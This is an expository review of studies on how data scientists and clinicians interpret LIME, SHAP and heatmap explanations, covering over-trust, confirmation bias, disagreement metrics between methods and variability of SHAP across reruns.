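Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, gave 11 data scientists at a large technology company a 1994 US census dataset with deliberately added problems. The models predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000. Five participants used SHAP to examine a boosted-tree model. The other six used a generalised additive model, which adds up one curve per feature, so anyone can plot exactly how it uses age or working hours.

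Every participant got a tutorial and a notebook with the charts, data and model, and answered a question aimed at each problem. The researchers marked generously, counting any sign of confusion or suspicion, or a request for more testing, as finding the problem.

| Problem | Found by |
|---|---|
| Age replaced by 38, the average, for 10% of the people earning over $50,000 | 4 of 11 |
| The same type of employer under three names, such as "Federal Employee" and "Federal Worker" | 1 of 11 |
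| Education included twice, in two columns | 3 of 11 |
| Working hours cut into arbitrary ranges | 3 of 11 |
| A model of 1994 incomes might not work today | 10 of 11 |
| Twenty misclassified people are too few to show how to improve the model | 8 of 11 |

The average participant found 2.5 of the six problems. Even that overstates how much the charts helped, since participants didn't need a chart to know that incomes have changed since 1994 or that twenty cases are not many. They found the four problems planted in the data only 11 times out of a possible 44. They were still confident: on a scale of 1 to 7, they rated their understanding of the charts 5.6 on average and the reasonableness of the explanations 5.0.

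The false ages made the predictions jump at 38. One participant, using the additive model, noticed that 38 had the strongest positive influence on income and commented, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." The chart plotted the model itself, so it showed the flaw accurately, and the participant still accepted it. Another participant, using SHAP, ran a statistical test on the data, found that it agreed with SHAP about age, and concluded, "All's good!" The test used the same altered records as the model, so it would have agreed whether or not the ages were real.

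Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists with the same data and models. About half saw the real charts. The others saw charts in which the researchers had rearranged the feature names so that the least important features appeared most important. The two groups rated the explanations about equally reasonable and the model about equally ready to deploy. Across the whole survey, only 18.3 per cent rated the model as not ready, and 14.2 per cent were neutral.

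People who saw the rearranged charts did have less confidence that the model was reasonable. But the model was the same in both groups, so the respondents were blaming it for a fault in the chart. Kaur and colleagues nonetheless treat the drop in confidence as reassuring.

Many respondents seem to have judged the charts by whether they could tell a story about them. One who saw a rearranged SHAP chart pointed to a college education, full-time work and marriage, and wrote that the high income "makes actual sense". Only 5.6 per cent of respondents could accurately describe the score axis of the charts for individual predictions, and 54.6 per cent did not understand it at all. It is hard to do much better without knowing what the bars measure, because that leaves only the names of the features to go on.

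Respondents with more experience of machine learning, and those who read the charts more accurately, tended to give lower deployment ratings. The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, and there were exceptions. A respondent with two months' experience worried about the spike in the late thirties, while one with four years' experience saw no red flags in a rearranged chart.

### Clinicians and biased predictions

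In a randomised study published in JAMA in 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested whether explanations protect clinicians from a biased model. The explanations were heatmaps marking the areas of a chest X-ray that mattered most to the model. Because the heatmaps did not come from LIME or SHAP, the study is evidence about how people respond to an odd explanation, not about how good those two methods are.

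According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the 457 participants were hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. They diagnosed patients with acute respiratory failure from written descriptions, test results and X-rays. The Hospitalist reports that 226 participants saw heatmaps with the predictions and 231 saw only the predictions.

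Live Science's *Biased AI can make doctors' diagnoses less accurate* describes how each clinician diagnosed nine patients: two alone, six with a model's prediction, and one with advice from an imaginary colleague who was always right. Three of the six predictions came from deliberately biased models. One overestimated the chance of pneumonia in patients over 80, and another overestimated the chance of heart failure in patients with obesity.

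| What the clinician saw | Correct diagnoses |
|---|---|
| No prediction | about 73% |
| Standard model, prediction only | 75.9% |
| Standard model, prediction and heatmap | 77.5% |
| Biased model, prediction only | 61.7% |
| Biased model, prediction and heatmap | about 64% |

The last figure is the accuracy without heatmaps plus the 2.3 points that heatmaps recovered, according to Healthcare Dive. That gain was not statistically significant, and clinicians who had the heatmaps were still about nine points less accurate than if they had never seen the biased model. Live Science reports that the share of correct treatment choices also fell, from 70.3 per cent without a model to 55.1 per cent with a biased one, whether or not there was a heatmap.

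The heatmaps for the age-biased model plainly highlighted low bone density, which is common in old people and irrelevant to pneumonia. Clinicians know that pneumonia is in the lungs, so this case closely resembles that of the snow behind the husky. But the students already knew what animal was in the photograph, had training in machine learning and had to say how the algorithm worked. The clinicians had to treat a patient, and since they were right about 73 per cent of the time on their own, they had some reason to consult the model. Jabbour stressed that a clinician has to understand what the explanation is communicating, and a coloured patch over a rib does not make it clear that the model is inferring the patient's age.

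The study was limited to an online survey with no live patients, and none of the participants were radiologists, who might have read the heatmaps better. But explanations seem to add little for specialists with a good model either. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review, describes a study of 35 neurosurgeons who read brain scans. They were right 82.5 per cent of the time on their own, 87.7 per cent with a model's prediction and 88.5 per cent with the prediction and an image explanation. The gain from adding the explanation was not statistically significant.

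### Expertise and confirmation bias

Confirmation bias is the tendency to accept evidence that fits what one already believes and to look for faults in evidence that doesn't. Plausibility checks are very prone to it. The loan officer, for example, will question LIME's kernel width only when a chart differs from the order she wrote down.

Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, watched 23 data scientists think aloud while using SHAP on passenger records from the Titanic. They classed 12 as experts and 11 as novices, based on an AI literacy test and an interview. All were between 21 and 30, so even the experts did not have decades of practice. The experts formed hypotheses about the data early and used SHAP to check them. One said, "once I look at explanations I try to justify it against my intuition". Many experts stopped consulting the charts once they felt they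 understood enough.

Several experts also noticed suspicious patterns that came from the data or the model, but they blamed SHAP and took the patterns as another reason to ignore it. Only two distinguished faults in the data and model from faults in SHAP and realised that the charts had helped to expose a problem.

The novices made the opposite mistake and treated SHAP's output as the truth. They readily made up reasons for whatever the charts showed, for instance that first-class passengers survived because they probably had more lifeboats. One novice remembered a chart backwards, as showing that men were more likely to survive, and then decided that the explanation for an individual passenger agreed with it.

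On ten questions about the data and the model, the novices averaged 80.9 per cent and the experts 74.2 per cent. With groups this small, the difference could easily be chance, since it is slightly smaller than its standard error of about seven points. Both groups were confident, at 5.95 and 6.1 out of 7. Naqvi and colleagues plausibly describe how confirmation bias enters the work, but they did not measure it. Measuring it would require randomly giving people different expectations and then showing them the same chart.

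In *Reducing Labeling Effort in Architecture Technical Debt Detection through Active Learning* (2026), ten experts rated LIME and SHAP explanations of a model that detects architecture technical debt, meaning design shortcuts that make software harder to change later. LIME averaged 4.10 for causality and SHAP 3.10. For confidence, LIME averaged 3.70 and SHAP 3.50, a difference of two points in total across the ten experts. SHAP scored slightly higher for informativeness, with 3.50 against 3.30.

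The experts said that an explanation's usefulness often depended on whether the highlighted features were relevant. By that standard, a chart that accurately shows a model relying on irrelevant words would get a poor rating, even though developers most need to see that chart. Ratings also don't measure whether explanations improve people's decisions. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) sets out a randomised experiment to test this, in which analysts judge cases with and without Shapley explanations. The researchers compare accuracy, confidence and time taken so they can identify explanations that increase trust without improving decisions.

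Some evidence suggests that people who understand a chart are harder to fool. *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025) showed people biased models through six kinds of chart and measured their comprehension, perception of bias and trust in the model. Two were SHAP charts: the waterfall plot, which shows the contributions as successive steps, and the force plot, which sets opposing contributions against each other along one line.

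| Chart | Comprehension | Perceived bias | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 41.2 | 14.2 | 50.2 |
| SHAP waterfall plot | 39.7 | 12.6 | 52.0 |
| SHAP force plot | 38.7 | 15.0 | 45.8 |
| ELI5 (a table of feature weights) | 36.3 | 13.9 | 51.4 |
| Ceteris paribus profiles (curves for changing one feature at a time) | 23.9 | 10.5 | 58.3 |
| Anchors (if-then rules) | 23.0 | 11.9 | 53.9 |

People found the biased models most trustworthy when shown the two charts they understood least. Because the models were biased, lower trust was the better response, and LIME and SHAP did fairly well by that measure. High trust in an explained model may just mean that people didn't understand the explanation, but the charts differ in content as well as design, so the figures don't isolate the effect of comprehension.

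### Three readings of an odd explanation

Suppose LIME's chart for a refused applicant ranks the length of her email address as the most important feature. The model may be faulty, as it was when it relied on snow. The explanation may also be wrong, perhaps because of sampling noise or because LIME generated artificial applicants who could not exist. Or the chart may be accurate, and the model may have found a real pattern that the analyst did not know about.

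People mistake unfaithful explanations for strange models, and vice versa. Kaur and colleagues' respondents lost confidence in a model because of a chart that the researchers had scrambled, and Naqvi and colleagues' experts blamed SHAP for faults in the data and model. Wang and Wang showed with an altered digit classifier that people can't use plausibility to work out which is at fault. If the model is strange and the explanation is also unfaithful, the resulting chart could look like anything, including a sensible one.

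They also altered photographs, in ways people could not see, until an image network with random, untrained weights classified 99.956 per cent of them correctly. Heatmaps for this network were much worse at picking out the objects in the photographs than heatmaps for a trained network. The heatmaps may well have been right, because the untrained network had never learned anything about objects, but most viewers who knew only its accuracy would probably blame the heatmap method.

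The third reading needs the most knowledge of the subject. In one task in *Sparks of Explainability*, a classifier separates two plant families by their leaves. The researchers chose families that people can't tell apart by leaf shape, so that people would have to learn from features such as the veins and the leaf margin. An explanation that highlights veins could look odd to a layperson and still point to a real botanical difference.

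A pattern can also hold in one dataset but nowhere else. Ribeiro and colleagues cite a medical dataset in which the patient's ID number was strongly correlated with the diagnosis. A model that used the ID would score well on held-out records from the same source but fail on new patients. Even a pattern that holds everywhere may be one a lender should not use. One of Kaur and colleagues' respondents saw that marital status was the top predictor of income and asked whether lenders should then approve loans for married people but not single people. That is a good question, but it is not evidence that the model or the chart is inaccurate.

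The more often sound models produce odd charts, the less an odd chart should worry the analyst. Suppose 10 of a bank's 100 models are faulty, and the charts look odd for 8 of those 10 and for 18 of the 90 sound models. Then 8 of the 26 models with odd charts are faulty, so an odd chart raises the chance that a model is faulty from 10 per cent to about 31 per cent. That is enough reason to investigate the model but not to scrap it. The husky experiment doesn't show how often sound models produce odd charts, because it didn't include any sound models.

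With the same numbers, if reviewers notice only a quarter of the oddities, which was the success rate for the four planted data problems, they catch two of the ten faulty models and miss the other eight. An ordinary-looking chart offers even less assurance if somebody has a motive to hide something, because they can build a model that produces innocuous explanations while relying on something else.

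The analyst can tell the three readings apart by testing the model and checking new data. If she changes the length of the email address and the prediction stays the same, she has reason to doubt the chart, although she may need to try more than one change. If the prediction changes, the model uses the feature, and records from another source can show whether the pattern holds there. When the classifier that relied on "Posting" was tested on web pages, its accuracy fell from 94.0 to 57.3 per cent.

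## How data scientists choose between conflicting explanations

Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, of whom 88 per cent almost always ran several explanation methods on the same prediction and 84 per cent often found that the results conflicted. The researchers then measured these conflicts and asked people what they do about them, in a paper first posted in 2022 and published in 2024. All of their comparisons keep the model the same and change only the explanation method.

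### What counts as a disagreement

The interviewees saw a disagreement when charts had different features at the top, ranked the same features differently or gave a feature opposite signs. They also cared about the order of particular features, such as whether salary ranked above credit score. They did not count different scores alone as a disagreement, because raw scores from different methods are not comparable.

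Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into six measures, which can give very different verdicts on the same two charts. Suppose LIME (without binning) and SHAP explain the refusal of an applicant with a below-average income, and these are their top three features:

| Rank | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Missed payments (+) | Debt (+) |
| 2 | Debt (+) | Missed payments (+) |
| 3 | Income (−) | Income (+) |

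The simplest measure, feature agreement, is the share of the top $k$ features that the two lists have in common. If $T_A$ and $T_B$ are the sets of top features, it equals

$$\frac{|T_A\cap T_B|}{k}$$

Three stricter measures also divide by $k$, but count a shared feature only if its position, its sign or both match. The last two measures compare the order of any features the user selects, whether or not they are at the top of the chart. Here, the selected features are the same three.

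| Measure | What it counts | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Features in both lists | 3/3 |
| Rank agreement | Features in both lists at the same position | 1/3 |
| Sign agreement | Features in both lists with the same sign | 2/3 |
| Signed rank agreement | Features in both lists with the same position and sign | 0/3 |
| Rank correlation | Spearman's correlation between the two orders | 0.5 |
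| Pairwise rank agreement | Pairs of features that both methods put in the same order | 2/3 |

The rank correlation is $1-6\sum d^2/(n(n^2-1))$, where $d$ is the difference between a feature's two ranks and $n$ is the number of features. Two of the three features move by one place each, so the correlation is $1-12/24=0.5$.

These two charts agree perfectly by one measure and not at all by another. The opposite signs for income are not necessarily a mistake, because LIME measures a slope and SHAP measures a distance from the average. Agreement measures that compare signs still count them as a disagreement.

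The measures also have different chance levels. If two methods ranked $n$ features at random, feature agreement would average $k/n$, rank agreement $1/n$, pairwise rank agreement one half and rank correlation zero. In one of their main comparisons, Krishna and colleagues compared the top five of seven features. Random rankings would have an average feature agreement of 0.71, and no two rankings could score below 0.6, because any two sets of five out of seven features share at least three. The researchers found somewhat higher values for feature agreement and pairwise rank agreement than for the other measures, but these two measures also have the highest chance levels.

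### How far LIME and SHAP disagree

The seven features come from COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend. The researchers trained models to predict whether COMPAS had rated each defendant high or low risk. They also used German Credit, a dataset of 1,000 loan applicants with 20 features each. They trained a logistic regression, a neural network, a random forest and a boosted-tree model on each dataset, then explained the predictions for 1,198 defendants and 200 loan applicants.

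The researchers compared LIME, KernelSHAP and four methods that use the model's gradient, or slope. Tree-based models have no usable gradient, so only LIME and KernelSHAP could be run on all four models. The researchers used 2,000 samples per explanation for both methods after checking that more samples made little difference, so random noise is unlikely to account for much of what they found.

For the neural network on COMPAS, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for a number of defendants, meaning that one method tended to rank features in the opposite order to the other. The methods disagreed at least as much on the neural network as on the logistic regression, and about equally on the two kinds of tree model. They tended to disagree more on German Credit than on COMPAS. Krishna and colleagues suggest this is because complex models are harder to approximate with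 a simple function and more features can be ordered in more ways. But when they added datasets with 54 and 128 features, overall disagreement did not change drastically, although LIME and KernelSHAP agreed much less with the other methods on the largest dataset.

The German Credit models were also poor. The logistic regression was 65 per cent accurate and the neural network 64 per cent. Since 70 per cent of the applicants in the dataset are good risks, a lender who approved everyone would be right more often. Explanations of such weak models can still be correct, but the disagreement between them may not occur with a model that a bank would use.

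*Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) compares LIME and SHAP on a credit-risk dataset. When each feature's importance is measured across many applicants, the two methods share eight of their top ten features. The paper reports a Kendall's tau of 0.43 for the order of those eight. Kendall's tau is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order, so LIME and SHAP order 20 of the 28 pairs the same way and eight the opposite way. With only eight features, a correlation this strong could easily be chance ($p=0.18$).

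Even the correlation leaves out the biggest conflict. LIME's most important feature, whether the applicant owns a home outright, ranks eleventh under SHAP, so it is not among the eight shared features used to calculate the correlation. An analyst who reports overlap and correlation should also say which features appear in only one list.

LIME and KernelSHAP produce much more similar explanations for photographs than for tabular data. Krishna and colleagues ran both methods on ResNet-18, a network that recognises objects, and scored regions of each image instead of table columns.

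| LIME against KernelSHAP on images | Value |
|---|---|
| Feature agreement | 0.95 |
| Rank agreement | 0.85 |
| Sign agreement | 0.92 |
| Signed rank agreement | 0.82 |
| Rank correlation | 0.90 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | 0.93 |

The same result may not hold for a loan table. The image regions came from maps that outline whole objects, so many photographs probably had only a few regions to rank. Both methods also alter an image in the same way, by hiding some regions and keeping others. On a table, LIME may replace income with a quartile bin, while KernelSHAP takes incomes from background records. For a news article classifier that used each word as a feature, LIME had rank correlations of 0.4 to 0.6 with other methods, and KernelSHAP had only 0.2 to 0.4.

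### Why accurate methods differ

The source of disagreement is clearest among the gradient methods. The plain gradient consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over nearby points. Gradient×Input consistently agreed with Integrated Gradients. The first multiplies the gradient by the feature's value, and the second averages gradients along a path from a baseline to the instance, then multiplies the average by the feature's distance from the baseline. The plain gradient consistently disagreed with both of them.

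Explanations can conflict even for a linear model. Suppose a risk score adds 2 times the debt ratio to 0.5 times the number of missed payments, and an applicant has a debt ratio of 0.2 and three missed payments. The plain gradient and SmoothGrad both return 2 for the debt ratio and 0.5 for missed payments, so they rank the debt ratio first. Gradient×Input and Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero both return 0.4 and 1.5, so they rank missed payments first. The model is simple enough for anyone to understand, and all four methods describe it accurately.

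Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, give a general account of such patterns. They treat each method as finding the simple function $g$ that best matches the model $f$ near the instance $x$:

$$g^*=\arg\min_{g}\;\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim Z}\bigl[\ell(f,g,x,\xi)\bigr]$$

Here $\xi$ is a random alteration of the instance drawn from the distribution $Z$, which defines the neighbourhood, and $\ell$ measures the mismatch between $f$ and $g$. The plain gradient and SmoothGrad add small random amounts to the features. Gradient×Input and Integrated Gradients scale the features down towards zero. All four match the model's gradients. LIME and KernelSHAP switch features on and off and match the model's predictions, but they weight the altered cases differently from each other.

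On this account, disagreement is less alarming, because two methods that approximate the model over different neighbourhoods need not return the same scores. Agreement is also less impressive when the methods are similar, as with LIME and KernelSHAP, which use the same kind of alteration and the same measure of mismatch.

### What people do when charts conflict

Krishna and colleagues also asked 25 people, 13 working in academia and 12 in industry, to choose between conflicting explanations. Each person saw five pairs of charts. The two charts in a pair used different methods to explain the same prediction by the COMPAS neural network. The researchers told participants to assume that the network had correctly predicted a high risk.

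For each pair of methods, the researchers picked the defendant whose two charts had the highest rank correlation, so participants did not see the worst conflicts. Even so, participants said in 68 per cent of their answers that the charts mostly or completely disagreed. Everyone who saw the plain gradient beside SmoothGrad thought the two agreed to some extent, and everyone who saw it beside Integrated Gradients thought the two disagreed, as expected from the measures.

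Participants who saw a disagreement then said which chart they would rely on. In 38 per cent of cases, they chose the option "it depends". They favoured KernelSHAP most, choosing it in 66.7 per cent of the disagreements in which it appeared. Participants gave three main reasons for preferring a method.

The most common reason, at 33 per cent, was that the method had better theory behind it or a more recent paper. Recency is not evidence that an explanation is right. Theory is a better reason, but the theorem behind SHAP only establishes how to divide the gap between a prediction and the average prediction, not whether an analyst should be asking about that gap. People in industry gave this reason more often than academics did (42 per cent compared with 25 per cent).

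In almost as many answers, 32 per cent, people said that one chart matched their intuition better. They were using plausibility as a tie-breaker, and people who do this will usually pick the chart that confirms what they already thought. One academic admitted to relying on KernelSHAP because "it better aligns with my guess, which is not necessary true". Academics gave intuition as a reason in 40 per cent of their answers, and people in industry did so in 26 per cent.

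One answer shows how this can go wrong. A participant from industry preferred the plain gradient because it gave positive scores to features that seemed relevant to reoffending, including whether the defendant had reoffended within two years. However, the network was predicting a COMPAS score, which is calculated before anyone can know what the defendant will do over the next two years. The feature made the explanation more convincing to this participant, but if a model in a real court appeared to use it, the chart should prompt questions about the data.

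The third reason, at 23 per cent, was that LIME and SHAP are the usual methods for tabular data. Participants often gave no further justification. Popular methods are well documented, and colleagues can read their charts, but popularity is not evidence that either chart describes the model.

A more useful answer came from a participant who said the choice depended on whether the purpose was to compare the defendant with some baseline or to understand how the model behaves for cases very close to the defendant's. SHAP suits the first purpose because it gives each feature a share of the gap from the baseline, and LIME suits the second because it estimates the model's slope near the case. Once the analyst has decided which she wants, many conflicts disappear because only one chart is relevant.

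The researchers then asked about participants' own work. Twenty had used explanation methods before, and 19 answered these questions. Fourteen had run into disagreements, and three of the other five said they hadn't really paid attention to the issue.

| How they resolve disagreements at work | People | Share of the 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Personal rules, such as using a favourite method or the one with the best documentation | 7 | 50% |
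| No method, or unsure | 5 | 36% |
| Another measure, such as a test of faithfulness | 2 | 14% |

According to the paper's conclusion, which combines the first two rows, 86 per cent of respondents either used ad hoc rules or were uncertain. That is 12 people, and one person changing their answer would move the figure by seven points. The result suggests that practitioners have no common procedure, and the exact percentages matter less.

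Krishna and colleagues recommend deciding what an explanation is for and then picking the method that does it best. For example, Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju recommend the method whose simple function best reproduces the model's behaviour over the cases of interest. In the earlier step model, risk jumps from 0.3 to 0.9 when the debt ratio passes 0.4. For the applicant with a debt ratio of 0.7, LIME with a narrow kernel fits a function that predicts 0.9 at every debt ratio, which is exactly right above 0.4 but wrong at 0.2. An analyst can therefore use it to study the effect of small repayments, but not to compare the applicant with the average borrower.

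### The case for trusting agreement

Conflicting charts call for caution, so charts that agree might seem to deserve more trust. Kathirgamanathan, Andrienko and colleagues (2026) make the best case for this in *XALIGN*. The XALIGN interface shows TreeSHAP, KernelSHAP and LIME scores side by side for one random forest, with if-then rules extracted from its trees. They argue that when the methods agree, there is stronger evidence that the explanation "is not an artifact of one particular technique".

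They tested it on the German Credit dataset, using a forest of 200 trees that was 75.67 per cent accurate. All three methods associated savings below 100 Deutschmarks with bad credit, and many of the extracted rules supported this. All three also showed that long loans and large loans tended to push predictions towards bad credit. If one method had a bug or an unlucky sample, comparing it with the other two would probably have revealed the problem.

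Kathirgamanathan and colleagues say that agreement shows only that the methods give compatible descriptions of what a model learned, not that the model is correct, fair or causally valid. They judged agreement by eye, from scores averaged over all the applicants in each range of values. Two methods can agree on these averages and still give different reasons for the decision about one applicant.

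In one exception, all three attribution methods agreed about the feature recording an applicant's other instalment plans, but the rules contradicted them. The rules may be misleading here, because XALIGN counts how many rules mention a range of values without considering how many applicants those rules affect. In a second case study, on weather data, one feature appeared in many rules but barely changed the predictions. Still, the rules come straight from the trees, while LIME and KernelSHAP infer the model's behaviour from altered inputs. A conflict with the rules therefore deserves more attention than agreement from another attribution method.

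The scores for age are odder. TreeSHAP and LIME both scored several of the middle and higher age ranges as signs of good credit, but KernelSHAP scored them near zero. TreeSHAP and KernelSHAP both estimate Shapley values, so their scores should be closer to each other than to LIME's. The gap could come from different background data, sampling error, or KernelSHAP's default of selecting ten features and setting the rest to zero. An analyst who sees this pattern should check the settings before concluding anything about age.

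Three specialists tested the interface, and all thought it would help them avoid trusting a model too much. Only one agreed that they understood why the model had made its prediction, and the other two were unsure. The study did not measure whether the interface changed anyone's decisions.

### When methods share their errors

Agreement between explanation methods is weaker evidence when they tend to make the same errors. Suppose a model has ten features, and each of two methods names the wrong one as most important for 20 per cent of applicants. If their errors are independent, both methods are right for 64 per cent of applicants and name the same wrong feature for only about 0.4 per cent, so when they agree, they are right more than 99 per cent of the time. If they always make the same errors, they agree on every applicant but are right only 80 per cent of the time, so the second method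 adds no information.

Variants of SHAP are close to the second case. In *Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data* (2025), several SHAP methods ranked the same ten features highest on the German Credit dataset, which the paper attributes to their shared way of computing the scores. LIME's top ten included only six of those features. Three SHAP charts that agree are a useful check on the software, but they provide little more evidence about the model than one chart would.

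LIME and SHAP differ, but in their usual forms both alter features regardless of which combinations occur in real life. Suppose a credit bureau flags everyone who has missed a payment and nobody else. Half of a lender's applicants have both the missed payment and the flag, and the other half have neither. No training record has one without the other, so the data doesn't determine how the model treats an applicant who has only one.

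| Missed payment | Bureau flag | Share of applicants | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 50% | 0.2 |
| Yes | Yes | 50% | 0.6 |
| Yes | No | None | 0.9 |
| No | Yes | None | 0.1 |

For an applicant with both a missed payment and a bureau flag, SHAP scores the missed payment 0.30 and the flag −0.10. LIME, with its default kernel and both columns treated as categories, scores them about 0.58 and −0.22. The order and signs match, so the two explanations agree perfectly on all six of Krishna and colleagues' measures. According to both charts, the bureau flag made this applicant look safer.

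That conclusion depends entirely on the last two rows, which describe people who don't exist. Swapping their predictions, so that a missed payment alone gives 0.1 and a flag alone gives 0.9, doesn't change the prediction for any real applicant. But it reverses both methods' explanations, which still agree perfectly. Both now rank the flag first and show the missed payment making the applicant look safer.

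Somebody could also exploit this. Kathirgamanathan and colleagues cite research showing that adversarial models can manipulate both LIME and SHAP. An analyst can reduce the risk by looking for columns that nearly always move together and scoring them as one feature.

A comparison with a method built on different principles is more informative. *On Formal Feature Attribution and Its Approximation* (2023) scores a feature by how often it appears in minimal sufficient reasons, which are the smallest sets of feature values that guarantee the prediction whatever the other features are. On 11 tabular datasets, the Kendall's tau between LIME's ranking of features and the formal ranking ranged from −0.36 to 0.22. On another measure of agreement, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives most weight to the top of the ranking, LIME scored between 0.39 and 0.68 and SHAP between 0.44 and 0.67. These figures show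 that an analyst who wants to know which features guaranteed a refusal can't find out from LIME or SHAP, even if the two agree. They don't prove that either method is wrong, because formal attribution measures something different.

Conflicting explanations also cause problems when researchers use established methods to validate new ones. Some had judged attention weights, which show how much a language model draws on each word, by how closely they correlated with other explanations. Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2021) compared attention with LIME, two SHAP variants and two gradient-based methods in *Order in the Court*, and found that in most cases none of them agreed. If the established methods disagree with one another, a new method's correlation with one of them is weak evidence of its quality.

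### Making explanations agree

Some people prefer to remove the disagreement, most simply by merging the charts into one. This can reduce noise when the methods estimate the same thing, as KernelSHAP and TreeSHAP do if they have the same background data and output scale, but it works badly when they estimate different things. For the step model, SHAP scores debt at 0.48 and the missed payment at 0.10, while LIME with a narrow kernel scores them at 0 and 0.10. If the analyst scales each method's scores to add up to 1 and averages them, debt gets 0.41 and the missed payment 0.59. The merged chart puts the missed payment first and makes debt look moderately important. But debt matters far more than the missed payment in explaining why this applicant differs from the average, and it doesn't matter at all for small changes.

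*Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* tests the hypothesis that SHAP and LIME agree on the top features and that combining them is therefore more robust. The results supported this for the choice of top ten features but not for their order. A lender could therefore reasonably merge the two lists to decide which features to investigate. The merged list isn't enough to explain an individual refusal, because the applicant will want to know which feature mattered most.

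Data scientists can also change the model so that its explanations conflict less. *New AI Study Tackles the Transparency Problem in Black-Box Models* describes a training method that rewards a model when different explanation methods agree about it. On an electricity dataset, this raised the correlation between LIME and other methods and lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points. But if a model was trained to produce agreement, that agreement is no longer independent evidence about how the model works. The explanations also describe the new model, so they can't justify decisions that the old one made.

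## How explanations change with reruns and settings

Two experiments from 2026 measured how much explanations change when an analyst reruns a method or prepares the data differently. In one, rerunning SHAP with new background records often changed the top features. The other compared the effect of grouping people's ages into bins with the variation between reruns, and the order of the features barely changed.

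### Redrawing the background records

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, measured how often SHAP gives different explanations for the same person. Training a model usually involves some randomness, such as the starting weights of a neural network, and KernelSHAP usually takes its background data from a random sample of records. The researchers controlled these separately with a model seed and an explainer seed, numbers that fix the outcome of a random process. When they changed only the explainer seed, the model, the person and the prediction stayed the same, so any change in the explanation came from SHAP. When they changed only the model seed, any change came from retraining.

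Each background had 100 records, a common size in SHAP's own tutorials. Five runs per person gave ten pairs of explanations to compare. The researchers did this for a decision tree, a random forest, XGBoost and two neural networks. One of the networks, FT-Transformer, is designed for tables and uses the same basic design as language models. The two small datasets were German Credit and a medical dataset on diabetes. The two large ones were ACS Income, from a US census survey, and Give Me Some Credit, which records whether borrowers fell seriously behind on their payments.

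The lender's linear model from the earlier example shows how a new background can reorder a chart. SHAP scores debt at $0.5(0.7-\bar d)$ and the missed payment at $0.5(1-\bar m)$, where $\bar d$ and $\bar m$ are the background averages. With all applicants as the background, the scores are 0.20 and 0.25. A random sample of $n$ applicants has slightly different averages, so the gap between the two scores varies around 0.05 with a standard deviation of

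$$0.5\sqrt{\frac{0.2^2+0.5^2}{n}}\approx\frac{0.27}{\sqrt n}$$

With 100 records this is 0.027, and debt comes first in about 3 per cent of runs. With 40 records it is 0.043, and debt comes first in roughly 12 per cent. Each chart is correct for its own background and satisfies the sum rule, because the average prediction changes with the scores.

Hwang and colleagues give a much worse case from German Credit. An FT-Transformer put an applicant's probability of being a bad risk at 0.94. One SHAP run ranked the credit amount, existing credits and loan duration highest. Another run, with the same model and applicant, ranked savings, checking account status and credit history highest, so the two top-three lists had no feature in common. All five runs together looked like this:

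| Feature | Median score | Range of scores | Range of ranks | Runs in the top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Savings | 0.055 | 0.028 to 0.065 | 1 to 4 | 3 of 5 |
| Checking account | 0.050 | 0.025 to 0.065 | 1 to 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Credit amount | 0.042 | 0.018 to 0.088 | 1 to 6 | 3 of 5 |
| Credit history | 0.038 | 0.005 to 0.047 | 3 to 11 | 3 of 5 |
| Loan duration | 0.020 | 0.015 to 0.070 | 2 to 5 | 2 of 5 |
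| Existing credits | 0.004 | 0.004 to 0.084 | 2 to 11 | 1 of 5 |

A loan officer would probably accept any of these features as a reason for refusal, so she would find either chart plausible. If she saw only one, she would have no reason to suspect the other existed.

But this applicant is far from typical. For the median German Credit applicant, three features appeared in the top three in at least four of the five runs.

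### How much of the ranking changes

To judge whether a difference between two runs was large, Hwang and colleagues compared it with simulated differences. For rankings they used the Mallows model, which starts from one order of the features and shuffles it. It gives each order $\pi$ a probability proportional to

$$q^{\,d(\pi,\pi_0)}$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting order and $d$ counts the pairs of features that have changed places relative to it. At $q=0$ nothing moves, and as $q$ approaches 1 every order becomes equally likely. The researchers simulated pairs of rankings with $q$ at 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, and used the lowest average difference as their threshold.

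This baseline tells us less than it seems to. The researchers chose values of $q$ that matched the variability they had observed, so crossing the threshold doesn't show that SHAP varies more than it should. For top-three lists, the threshold is also so low that replacing a single feature crosses it. The results are therefore simply the percentages of pairs of runs whose top-three lists differ. These are the figures for FT-Transformer with randomly chosen backgrounds:

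| Dataset | Records | Features | Top-three lists differ | Top feature differs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 988 | 16 | 28% | 4.4% |
| Diabetes | 392 | 8 | 30% | 5.9% |
| ACS Income | 45,960 | 8 | 24% | not given |
| Give Me Some Credit | 45,000 | 10 | 49% | 42.9% |

On the two small datasets, most of the changes are to the second- or third-ranked feature. On Give Me Some Credit, an analyst who ran SHAP twice would get a different top feature for more than 40% of borrowers.

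For the scores themselves, the researchers used another baseline. They measured the Euclidean distance between the scores of two explanations and compared it with the distance between two random divisions of a total of 0.4 among the features. Almost no pair of runs exceeded this baseline. But for ten features, the lowest threshold under the paper's formula is about 0.125. On Give Me Some Credit, explanations with a random background were on average only 0.006 to 0.010 away from one that used the whole training set, so they had little chance of exceeding it. Hwang and colleagues rightly warn that a small distance can hide a large change in the ranking, since a tiny change in scores can reorder features whose scores are close together.

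### Small datasets, large datasets and confident predictions

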